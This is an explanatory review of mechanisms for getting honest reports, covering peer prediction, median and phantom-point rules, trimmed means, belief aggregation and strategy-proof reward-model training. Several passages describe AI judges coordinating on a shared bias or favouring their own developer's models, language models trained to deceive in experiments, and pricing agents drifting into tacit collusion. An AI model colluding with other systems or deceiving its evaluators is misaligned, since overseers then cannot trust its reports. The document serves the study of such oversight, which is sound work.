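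A rater who has a bad experience can't be sure that the product is bad. Even allowing for the chance that it's good, the rater expects to score 0.15 by saying "bad" and −0.19 by saying "good". The bad experience is evidence that such experiences are common, and people who had good experiences lack that evidence, so the rater expects the crowd to underestimate how many will say "bad". A second score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict carefully.

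If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will too, "good" is exactly as common as predicted and scores 0. Honest answers score higher. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this is guaranteed only when a very large number of people answer each question. A later version works with small groups, but it lets everyone get the maximum score by giving the same answer.

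The truth serum also assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is. Shnayder and colleagues think methods that collect only verdicts are more likely to be adopted, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Lehmann (2024), reviewing truth serums, also suggests that simple methods may be easier to test and apply.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

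When raters judge many items, the overseer can check whether they agree because of what they saw or because they always say the same thing. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose paying two raters for agreeing on an item both have judged, and subtracting the rate at which one rater's verdicts on some items match the other's verdicts on different items.

In the product example, honest raters agree 62.5% of the time when they rate the same product and 54.5% of the time when they rate different products. If full agreement is worth $1, each rater earns the difference between the two rates, 8 cents on average. Raters who always say "good" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

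A rater with a bad experience no longer gains by hiding it. Reporting "bad" matches the other rater's report on the same product 46% of the time and a report on a random product 35% of the time, so it earns 11 cents on average. Reporting "good" loses 11 cents on average, because the corresponding rates are 54% and 65%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The overseer needn't know how common good products are, but the raters must be right more often than not and must not know whom they will be compared with. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers.

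Scales with more steps can reward misreporting because neighbouring grades are correlated. If one grader thinks an essay deserves a 1, another is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 2, so two graders can earn more by both reporting 1 for every essay that deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments by students on online courses. Merging grades in this way would have increased the graders' rewards on about two thirds of the questions with three possible grades and on every question with more than three.

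One solution is to count two grades as agreeing whenever they tend to occur together. The overseer has to know which pairs do, or estimate this from many reports. No strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, but some may earn the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honesty can be strictly better only if each grade tends to occur with a different set of grades. If 1 and 2 tend to occur with the same grades, a rater who wants to lower the average can write 1 instead of 2 without reducing their reward.

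*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) offers a stronger guarantee, under which a rater earns at least as much by being honest as by any other strategy, whatever the other raters do. Chen and colleagues apply this approach to language models that judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, they multiply the number of answers both call correct by the number both call incorrect, then subtract the product of the two disagreement counts. If the judges agree on 4 correct and 4 incorrect answers and disagree once in each direction, the result is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. A judge who calls everything correct always gets 0. The payment is the product of the results for two separate batches of answers.

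Chen and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy by over 10% compared with existing methods on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But their set-up keeps each judge close to an honest starting point, so the gains are weak evidence of how the method would perform with a judge that begins with a reason to lie.

Subtracting chance agreement also doesn't reveal what the raters are agreeing about. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2016 objection by Gao and others that raters may do better by coordinating on something the overseer never asked about. For example, two AI judges could call every long answer "good" and every short one "bad". If half the answers are long, the judges agree 100% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 50 cents, compared with 8 cents for the honest raters in the product example. A shared bias toward long answers from their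 training would have the same effect without any planning.

### Scoring language models by what their answers predict

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends peer prediction to long written answers. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, calculates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one. It scores ln 4, or about 1.39, if its answer makes the first answer four times as probable, and about −0.69 if it makes the first answer half as probable.

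An answer can score well without resembling the others if it helps the expert predict them. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong can't help the expert predict a better-informed answer. The expert has to give honest probabilities but doesn't need to know the solution.

Qiu and colleagues made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The expert model that supplied the scores had only 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. The same training worked less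 well when a judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the answers directly.

Another test measured how well the scores separated honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it improved as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads. An honest answer then improves its predictions more, and a deceptive one harms them more.

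More capable experts could make the scores misleading. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. The negative correlations mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome keeps correlations low, but that can't explain why these turned negative. They advise choosing an expert by testing it on questions with known answers.

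That advice is harder to follow in subjects where few answers are certain, and the method's performance also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer who used the method to find a good expert in mathematics could not assume that the method would work for ethical questions or forecasts of AI risk.

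Whether honest participants score higher also depends on how many others are deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

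The theory assumes that the models share prior beliefs, or that there are many varied participants and experts. It doesn't cover collusion. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and didn't test any model with a stake in the result. Most of the deceptive models were instructed to deceive, and none had to give up another goal to earn a higher score.

### When the reporter has a stake

Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude raters who misreport a restaurant's quality to send it more business. Research on peer prediction in academic peer review has likewise concentrated on reviewers with no stake in any specific outcome, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026).

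In the product example, a rater who had a good experience loses only about 3 cents on average by saying "bad". On a panel of ten, that lie lowers the share of "good" verdicts by 10 percentage points, which a competitor of the manufacturer might be willing to pay 3 cents to achieve.

Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments until they outweigh the rater's other interests. If the lie is worth $100 to the competitor, the maximum payment for one verdict would have to exceed $3,200. The overseer would also have to guess how much the lie was worth. On a numerical scale, the payment works like the accuracy payment in the formula for mixed motives, so a small payment barely reduces exaggeration.

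Scoring against peers also works poorly when several reporters want the same result, because those who exaggerate in the same way confirm one another's reports. If all the other raters always say "bad", a rater who joins them earns 71 cents, while an honest one earns an average of 57. A score based on the true outcome penalises exaggeration however many people exaggerate.

A much smaller faction can also give honest raters a reason to misreport. After a good experience, a rater earns more by saying "good" only if the other rater has at least a 62% chance of saying "good". That chance is 71% when everyone is honest. If about one in eight of the other raters always says "bad", the chance drops below 62%, and an honest rater who knows about the faction would earn more by saying "bad" too.

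Dasgupta and Ghosh's method resists this faction better. Members who always say "bad" earn nothing, and everyone else still earns the most by being honest. But a faction that says "bad" only about one company's products and "good" about the rest can earn as much as the judges who went by length. AI judges that recognise and prefer answers from their own developer's models would have the same advantage.

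AI agents may also learn to cooperate without agreeing to do so. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes language models that set prices for competing sellers and ended up above the competitive level without being told to collude. It notes that the usual definitions of protection against coalitions don't cover this. AI judges trained on peer-prediction payments could similarly drift toward whatever verdicts made them agree.

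Miller and colleagues suggest making deliberate collusion harder by choosing which raters to compare only after the reports are in, but this would not reduce a bias that all the raters share. Gao and others recommend checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider such checks very wasteful for large crowds, and the checks work only if someone can establish the truth for at least some items.

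They also propose a cheaper method for raters who care only about payment. If each item has even a tiny chance of getting a trusted rater who reports honestly and is usually right, rating carefully and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium. The overseer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are. But a trusted rater does not change what a competitor gains by lowering the average, so lying can still benefit the competitor overall.

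## Does taking the median, or dropping extreme reports, remove the incentive?

A payment for accuracy or agreement has to outweigh what a reporter gains by steering the result. An overseer can instead combine the reports in a way that makes lying useless. Taking the median does this for reporters who have a fixed target for the result. Dropping the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest still leaves most reporters with a reason to exaggerate.

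### Why lying cannot help under the median

Suppose an odd number of people each report one number, and Ana wants the median to be as close as possible to her target. The other reports are fixed, and the starting point is the median when she reports her target.

If the median equals her target, she can't do better. If the median is higher, her report is already below it. Changing her report to another value below the median has no effect, because the same number of reports still lie on each side. Changing it to a value above the median either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from her target. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median is lower than her target.

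Ana doesn't need to know what the others will report or whether they are honest. The proof requires only that her preferences are single-peaked, meaning that on each side of her target, she prefers results closer to it.

With an even number of reporters, the median is usually the average of the two middle reports. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) note in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* that this version is not strategy-proof, meaning that a reporter can sometimes gain by misreporting. If four people want 2, 4, 6 and 8, honest reports give 5, but the person who wants 6 can get it by reporting 8. The overseer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or by adding one fixed number to the reports so that there is an odd number of values.

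A strategy-proof rule lets people safely report their target, the result they want published, which may differ from what they believe. Under the median, the security expert who believes 5% but wants the panel to publish 20% can safely report 20%, and has no reason to go higher or to report 5%.

### Moulin's theorem

Other rules besides the median are also strategy-proof, such as taking the lowest report. The person who made that report already has the result they want, and everyone else could only push the result down, away from their targets.

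Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that are strategy-proof for every possible set of single-peaked preferences. He assumed that each of n reporters states only their favourite value and that the rule treats everyone alike. As Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, the only such rules take the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed phantom points. If the result must also stay between the lowest and highest reports, n − 1 phantom points are enough. Without that requirement, the other two can set a floor and a ceiling for the result.

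These rules are strategy-proof for the same reason as the ordinary median, since a phantom point works like a report that never changes. No other rule is strategy-proof. If every report except Ana's is fixed, she can move the result within some range, from a to b, by changing hers. If an honest report didn't give her the point in that range closest to her target, she would lie to get it. So under a strategy-proof rule, the result must be the median of a, b and her report. The others' reports determine a and b, and applying the argument to each person in turn leads to Moulin's formula.

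With n − 1 phantom points in ascending order, the kth is the result when k people report the top of the scale and everyone else reports the bottom. An overseer who chooses the points is therefore deciding in advance what to do with a completely divided panel. For the five targets used earlier, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85, the choice has these effects:

| Phantom points | Result | Who has the power |
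|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | The lowest reporter |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | The middle reporter |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.65 | The second-highest reporter |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | Nobody, unless all five are on the same side of 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.40 | Shared, with a pull toward the centre |

Using the second-highest report might suit an overseer who thinks underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. It would take two alarmists to set the result. In 1954, the companies that ran Iran's oil industry adopted a rule that favoured lower votes. Each company voted for an annual output, weighted by its fixed share, and the consortium chose the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for or exceeded. With ten equal companies, that would be the fourth-lowest vote.

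Evenly spaced phantom points give 0.40, the same as the equilibrium average when everyone exaggerates. But people can now report their targets honestly, so the overseer also learns how much they disagree. Caragiannis and colleagues describe the general principle that an overseer who knows how people will manipulate a rule can build that manipulation into a new rule that takes honest reports.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives simpler descriptions of Moulin's rules. The version with evenly spaced points picks the highest figure y for which at least a share y of the panel reports y or more. In the example, it picks 0.40, because two of the five people, or 40%, report at least 0.40, and any higher figure would need a third person to report at least that much.

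The theorem depends on allowing every kind of single-peaked preference. If people may have any preferences over three or more possible results, a strategy-proof rule that can produce every result must let one person decide. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that more rules are strategy-proof if people care only about distance, so that a result 1 point too high is as bad as one 1 point too low. Under some of these rules, a small change in one report can make the result jump. For example, an overseer might round the median to a whole number. A middle reporter who wants 6.4 and cares only about distance is content with 6. One who would rather be 0.6 too high than 0.4 too low would report 6.6 to get 7.

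### Why dropping the extremes is not enough

Trimming does stop a lone exaggerator. In the earlier cyberattack example, eight experts reported $1 million and the ninth $37 million. If the overseer drops the highest and lowest reports, the average of the rest is $1 million.

The protection weakens when honest reports differ. With the five targets above, honest reports have a trimmed mean of (0.15 + 0.25 + 0.65)/3 = 0.35. The person who wants 0.85 can't raise it, because the overseer drops their report. But the person who wants 0.65 can report 1. The overseer then drops the 1 and keeps the 0.85, so the trimmed mean rises to 0.42. Because the 0.85 now counts, the person who wants 0.85 also has a reason to report 1, which raises the result to 0.47. The three people with low targets can respond by reporting 0, one after another, and the result falls to 0.43, 0.42 and then 0.33. Nobody can then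 bring the result closer to their target by changing only their own report.

A trimmed mean has too many Nash equilibria, a problem Louis and colleagues had to deal with in their theorems on trimming. If all five people report 0.9, nobody can change the result alone, because the overseer would drop the one report that differed. Everyone reporting 0.9 is therefore an equilibrium, even if they all want a result below 0.3. The same is true of any other shared report, and it is also true if the overseer takes the median.

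Louis and colleagues therefore look for a strong equilibrium, in which no group of people can all gain by changing their reports together. This rules out the panel stuck at 0.9, because its members would all gain by moving down together. They prove that a strong equilibrium always exists for an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences, and that all strong equilibria give the same result. Unless the overseer trims everything except the median, everyone whose target is below the result reports 0 and everyone whose target is above it reports 1.

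Their formula again uses phantom points. Suppose the overseer drops d reports from each end. If j people report 1 and the rest report 0, then j − d ones remain among n − 2d reports, so the phantom points are

(j − d)/(n − 2d), for j = 1, 2, …, n − 1,

with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The strategic result is the median of these points and the targets:

| Rule for five people | Phantom points | Strategic reports | Strategic result | Honest result |
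|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Drop one from each end | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1, or all honest | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Trimming changes the result here but doesn't change any of the strategic reports. Louis and colleagues prove that more trimming never moves the strategic result away from the median target or toward the middle of the scale. An overseer who trims to get a more moderate result may therefore get a more extreme one.

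Honest reports don't follow this pattern. If the targets are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, the honest result falls from 0.33 under the mean to 0.22 with one report dropped from each end, then rises to 0.30 under the median. The strategic results under the same three rules are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. Testing a trimmed mean on honest data could therefore mislead an overseer about how it will perform on a strategic panel.

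These theorems assume that everyone knows the others' targets. Someone who doesn't know them might hesitate to exaggerate, but in the Cyprus experiment, where people did know them, trimming made votes barely more honest.

### What the median costs

If honest errors follow a normal distribution, the mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimator. Caragiannis and colleagues put the median's expected squared error at about π/2, or 1.57, times the mean's. An overseer using the median would therefore need about 157 reports to match the precision of the mean of 100. The ratio is a little smaller in small panels, about 1.43 for five people. When honest people occasionally make huge errors, the median can be more precise than the mean.

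The median may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. If most experts expect little damage from an attack but a few have good reasons to expect an enormous amount, the median stays close to the low estimates however many experts the overseer adds. This is a drawback of ignoring how far the minority's reports lie from the rest. If three people report 10 and two report 90, the median is 10, and it would still be 10 if the two reported 20.

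When a panel is divided, the median can give one member much more influence than the mean would. If two members of a five-person panel report 10 and two report 90, the fifth can set the median anywhere from 10 to 90, but can move the mean by at most 20 points on a 100-point scale. Bribing one member of this panel could therefore change the result much more under the median than under the mean.

Ordinary collusion doesn't help under the median. Members who all want a lower result can't get one by lying together, and a majority that wants 90 can get it by reporting honestly. But someone could use bribes or fake reporters to control a majority of the reports. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni, 2015) considers traffic apps, where residents might misreport congestion to keep cars off their street and a hacker might invent many phones.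 If every phone measures the traffic perfectly, honest reporting is an equilibrium under the median as long as no coalition controls a majority of the reports. With a trimmed mean, the overseer must drop at least as many reports from each end as the largest coalition controls.

This protection is strong because all the honest phones report the same number. When honest reports differ, a minority can move the median. If a hacker adds four reports at the top of the scale to five honest ones, the median becomes the highest honest report. On a panel of three AI judges, two copies of one model would be a majority, and any bias they shared would largely determine the median.

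### The most accurate strategy-proof rule

Since Moulin's theorem lists every strategy-proof rule, an overseer can search the list for the most accurate one. Caragiannis and colleagues do this for reporters whose targets are independent draws from some population. The overseer wants to estimate the population's mean, while each reporter wants the estimate to be close to their own target.

If the population is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, and the ordinary median is hard to beat. Putting every phantom point at 0 would be more accurate if the true mean were 0, but much less accurate if it were far from 0. With an even number of reporters, however, adding a single phantom point anywhere is never less accurate than always taking the lower middle report or always taking the upper one. By symmetry, those two reports are equally accurate. The phantom point changes the result only by moving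 it from one of them toward the other, which reduces the error if the true mean lies in the same direction.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary median can be far from the mean when the population is lopsided. If slightly more than half of a large panel reports 1 and the rest report 0, the median is 1 but the mean is about 0.5. Adding evenly spaced phantom points to the reports before taking the median limits a large panel's error to 0.25. The worst-case squared error is then 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary median. No other strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike and stays within the range of the reports can do better.

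Suppose a rule gives a result of x, and a share G of its phantom points is below x. For x to be the median of the people's reports and the phantom points together, a share 1 − G of the reports must be below x. The rule uses only which side of x a report is on, so the result is the same whether those reports are all at 0 or all just below x. If they are at 0 and the rest are at x, the result exceeds the mean report by x(1 − G). If they are just below x and the rest are at 1, the result is below the mean by (1 − x)G. When x is 0.5, one of these errors must be at least 0.25.

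Renault and Trannoy found that exaggeration could also shift a plain average by at most 0.25 in a large group. So by this worst-case measure, no strategy-proof rule estimates the mean better than the plain average does when everyone exaggerates. Strategy-proofness instead gives an overseer the chance to see honest individual reports.

In less extreme cases, the better rule depends on how widely the reports vary. Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two rules for large panels whose targets followed a normal curve cut off at 0 and 1. Evenly spaced points did better for most of the curves they tried, especially wide ones, while the ordinary median did better for narrow ones. Evenly spaced points would be a poor choice for forecasts of rare events, where most reports may lie close to 0. They would give 10% in the earlier panel, where nine experts wanted between 1% and 9% and one wanted 20%.

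### When reporters want the right answer

The proof for the median assumes that Ana knows her target. If she wants the result to be correct, her target is the truth, and the other reports contain evidence about it that she hasn't seen, so an honest report may no longer be her best choice.

In the coin example, suppose three experts each have ten private flips that suggest 40, and the ten shared flips still suggest 60. Each honestly reports 50, so the median is 50, but the best estimate from all 40 flips is 45. An expert can reason that her report decides the result only when it falls between the other two. In that case, the others probably saw private flips much like hers, so she should report what the combined evidence suggests, which is about 45. Austen-Smith and Banks reasoned similarly about jurors whose votes are decisive.

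A reporter with a bias has an even stronger reason to misreport. Farokhi and colleagues extend their traffic model to phones that measure with error, and to owners who each want the result to differ from the truth by a certain amount, their bias. They conclude that each owner should report their measurement plus their bias, whatever the others report. If the biases are random and centred on zero, the median of a very large panel would then be correct.

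But this conclusion leaves out what an owner could learn from the other reports. Suppose Ana measures 50, wants the result to be 5 points above the truth, and reports 55. In a panel of five, the result is 55 only if two of the others report less and two report more. If their reports are honest and their measurements are as reliable as hers, the truth is probably closer to 54 than to 50. Ana would want a result of about 59, so 55 was too low. In a very large panel of honest colleagues, the others' median is almost exactly the truth, so she should report the highest number she can. Her report alone would barely move the result, but a large group with the same goal and reasoning could move it a lot.

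The median can also discard evidence that people report honestly. Suppose the three members of the faculty committee described earlier find 9, 5 and 4. The right rating is the average of their findings, 6, but the median is 5. If the first finding were 6 instead of 9, the right rating would fall to 5, but the median would still be 5.

### Experts who report whole distributions

Risk experts often give a probability for each level of damage instead of a single number. Taking the median separately for each level doesn't work, because the medians may not add up to 100%. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) proposes a method for cases where the overseer can't pay experts for accuracy, such as disasters and events in the distant future.

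Their method uses cumulative probabilities. For each threshold, the overseer asks how likely each expert thinks it is that the damage will stay at or below that threshold, and takes the median of the answers. Here is an example with three experts:

| | Low damage | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Expert B | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Expert C | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Separate medians | 30% | 20% | 30% |
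| Medians of cumulative probabilities | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The separate medians add up to only 80%. The experts' probabilities of low damage are 60%, 20% and 30%, with a median of 30%. Their probabilities of low or medium damage are 70%, 90% and 50%, with a median of 70%. These two medians leave 40% for medium damage and 30% for high damage.

Expert C might want the panel to publish a 50% chance of high damage, but can't raise the figure above 30% even by reporting 100%. Laraki and Varloot call a rule level-strategyproof if, for every threshold, no expert can bring the panel's probability of crossing it closer to their own by misreporting. Such a rule suits decisions that depend on whether a risk exceeds some level, even if nobody knows in advance which level will matter. It also makes honesty optimal for experts who judge the result by how far its cumulative curve is from their own.

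The protection doesn't extend to an expert who cares about a middle level. Expert A thinks medium damage has a 10% chance and might object to the published 40%. A can lower it to 20% by reporting 40%, 10% and 50% for the three levels. Laraki and Varloot show that some gap like this is unavoidable. If the panel's probability for every event depended only on the experts' probabilities for that event, the rule would have to be a weighted average, and the only level-strategyproof weighted averages give one expert all the weight.

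The median method can also erase minority views. If two experts are certain that damage will be low and the third is certain that it will be high, it gives a 100% chance of low damage. Laraki and Varloot's alternative adds evenly spaced phantom points at every threshold. With three experts, the points are 1/3 and 2/3, and the result is a 67% chance of low damage and a 33% chance of high damage.

But the method with phantom points can give no probability to an outcome that every expert considers possible. Suppose two experts give low, medium and high damage chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 30% and 60%. The phantom points put the cumulative figures for "low" and "low or medium" both at 67%, so the panel publishes a 0% chance of medium damage. The median method would publish the majority's forecast, with a 20% chance of medium damage and 10% for high damage. Laraki and Varloot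 prove that a level-strategyproof rule can avoid both this problem and giving probability to events that everyone rules out. But if the rule also treats all experts alike, it must use the same rank among their cumulative figures at every threshold, such as the lowest, the second-lowest or, as the median does, the middle one. Using the lowest means following whichever expert is most worried at each threshold.

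### The rules compared

The table applies to reporters who each have a fixed target and want the result close to it. For the last two rules, the target is a whole distribution.

| Rule | Who can gain by misreporting | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Almost anyone whose target differs from the result | Most of the information in individual reports |
| Trimmed mean | Most reporters, once others exaggerate | The same, along with some of the minority's influence |
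| Median of an odd panel | Nobody | Precision, and the strength of minority views |
| Average of the two middle reports in an even panel | People near the middle | The median's guarantee of honesty |
| Second-highest report | Nobody | Any check on two people who want a high result |
| Median with evenly spaced phantom points | Nobody | Accuracy when honest reports lie close together |
| Median of cumulative probabilities | Experts who care about a level in the middle | Minority forecasts |
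| Cumulative probabilities with evenly spaced phantom points | Experts who care about a level in the middle | Some outcomes that everyone considers possible |

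## Can many people's ratings train a reward model without rewarding exaggeration?

Taking the median protects a panel from exaggeration when it has to settle on one number. A reward model is harder to protect because it has to score every answer a chatbot might give. It also usually learns from comparisons, in which a rater says only which of two answers is better. Raters can still exaggerate in comparisons, even though there is no scale on which to give an extreme score.

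### From comparisons to a points-based vote

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score u and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

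Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the comparisons come from people who disagree, a reward model's scores rank the answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

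Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers the score if it wins fewer, until the predicted win rates match the actual ones. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

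A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks students to compare answers from its college-admissions chatbot. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the students have high incomes and would rather read about something else, those answers lose 80% of their comparisons, even if low-income students gain ten times as much from the information as the others lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average value.

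### How a rater gains by lying

Suppose five raters compare four answers in every possible pair. Three raters rank them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. One of those two then claims that C and D are both better than A:

| Answer | Win rate if all are honest | Win rate after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 73% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 33% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 7% |

If the developer trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer, the lie changes that answer from A to B, as the liar wanted. This weakness of the Borda count is well known, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that it gives raters a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

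To tell this lie, a rater has to know that A is B's main rival and has to see the pairs that set A against weaker answers. Raters can also exaggerate in a way that requires neither. Someone who finds two kinds of answer almost equally good will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. By always choosing the same one, the rater makes a slight preference look strong, because a more consistent choice implies a stronger preference in the Bradley–Terry model.

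### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. Each rater values an answer at a weighted sum of its measurable features. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons and picks the answer with the highest total value across raters.

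In one of their examples, one rater cares only about one feature, say detail, and another only about a second, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75 for B. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, the two weights on warmth cancel. A's total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins.

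Protecting the worst-off rater can still reward exaggeration. A method called MaxMin-RLHF picks the answer that leaves the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can exploit it by pretending to be very dissatisfied.

A single rater can do far more damage by faking a strong interest in something that doesn't matter to anyone. Suppose there are eleven raters and no weight can exceed 1. Ten care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh wants the chatbot to mention a certain product. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and doesn't mention the product. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for a very faint mention of the product, and 1 for using British spelling throughout. The true totals are 0.99 for A and at most 0.01 for B. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about British spelling, with a weight of 1,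 B's reported total becomes 1, so B wins and the group loses nearly all the benefit it could have had.

This attack works because the honest preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the system allows. To fake a strong preference for British spelling, the rater has to keep choosing answers that use it, whatever else they contain.

### Why no strategy-proof method always does well

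Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, every strategy-proof method will in some situations deliver at most about 1/k of the total benefit of the best policy (the rule a trained system uses to choose its answers). With ten raters, that is about a tenth, even with unlimited data.

The proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It applies to voting rules that pick one winner from any rankings the voters submit. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

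To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. They give each answer its own feature, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking of the answers. A training method then works as a voting rule, since it takes in rankings and selects an answer. If raters can't gain by lying to the method, the theorem implies that either one rater is a dictator or only two answers can ever win.

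In both cases, the winning answer can have a much lower total value than another answer. Suppose every rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0. The dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, with a total value of about 1, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, with a total value of almost k. If only two answers can ever win, every rater may value both at almost 0.

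Adding chance doesn't remove the limit. Gibbard later showed that a strategy-proof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictators and rules with only two possible winners. Suppose ten raters each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and every other answer at about 0. The shared second choice is worth almost 10 in total, but no dictator would pick it, so a lottery over dictators yields only about 1. If there are enough possible answers, the two-winner rules will hardly ever include the shared choice either.

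These are worst cases, and they arise only when raters may have any preferences. Moulin avoided the theorem by assuming single-peaked preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making an assumption about what the AI system can do.

### A median for every feature

Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights the rater reported.
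3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Judge each policy by its value under the least favourable plausible medians, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

The last step is a precaution against policies that look good only because of an estimation error.

The method relies on the system being able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters. A rater who likes detail could change that sign only by claiming to dislike detail, which would make the result worse for them.

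For example, three raters might give detail weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.9. The median is 0.2, so the system provides as much detail as it can. The third rater can't change this by reporting −100. Raters may still exaggerate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggeration does no harm as long as they keep the right sign. It can even help, because a slight preference might otherwise look like the opposite one by chance.

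With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, the method is exactly strategy-proof. With limited data, a rater's possible gain from lying is at most about

κ√(d/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The rater can't influence κ, which depends only on the pairs they were shown. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons.

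The second result limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one:

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median in place of a mean, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows as raters join. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it the same. It applies even if all the raters want the same thing.

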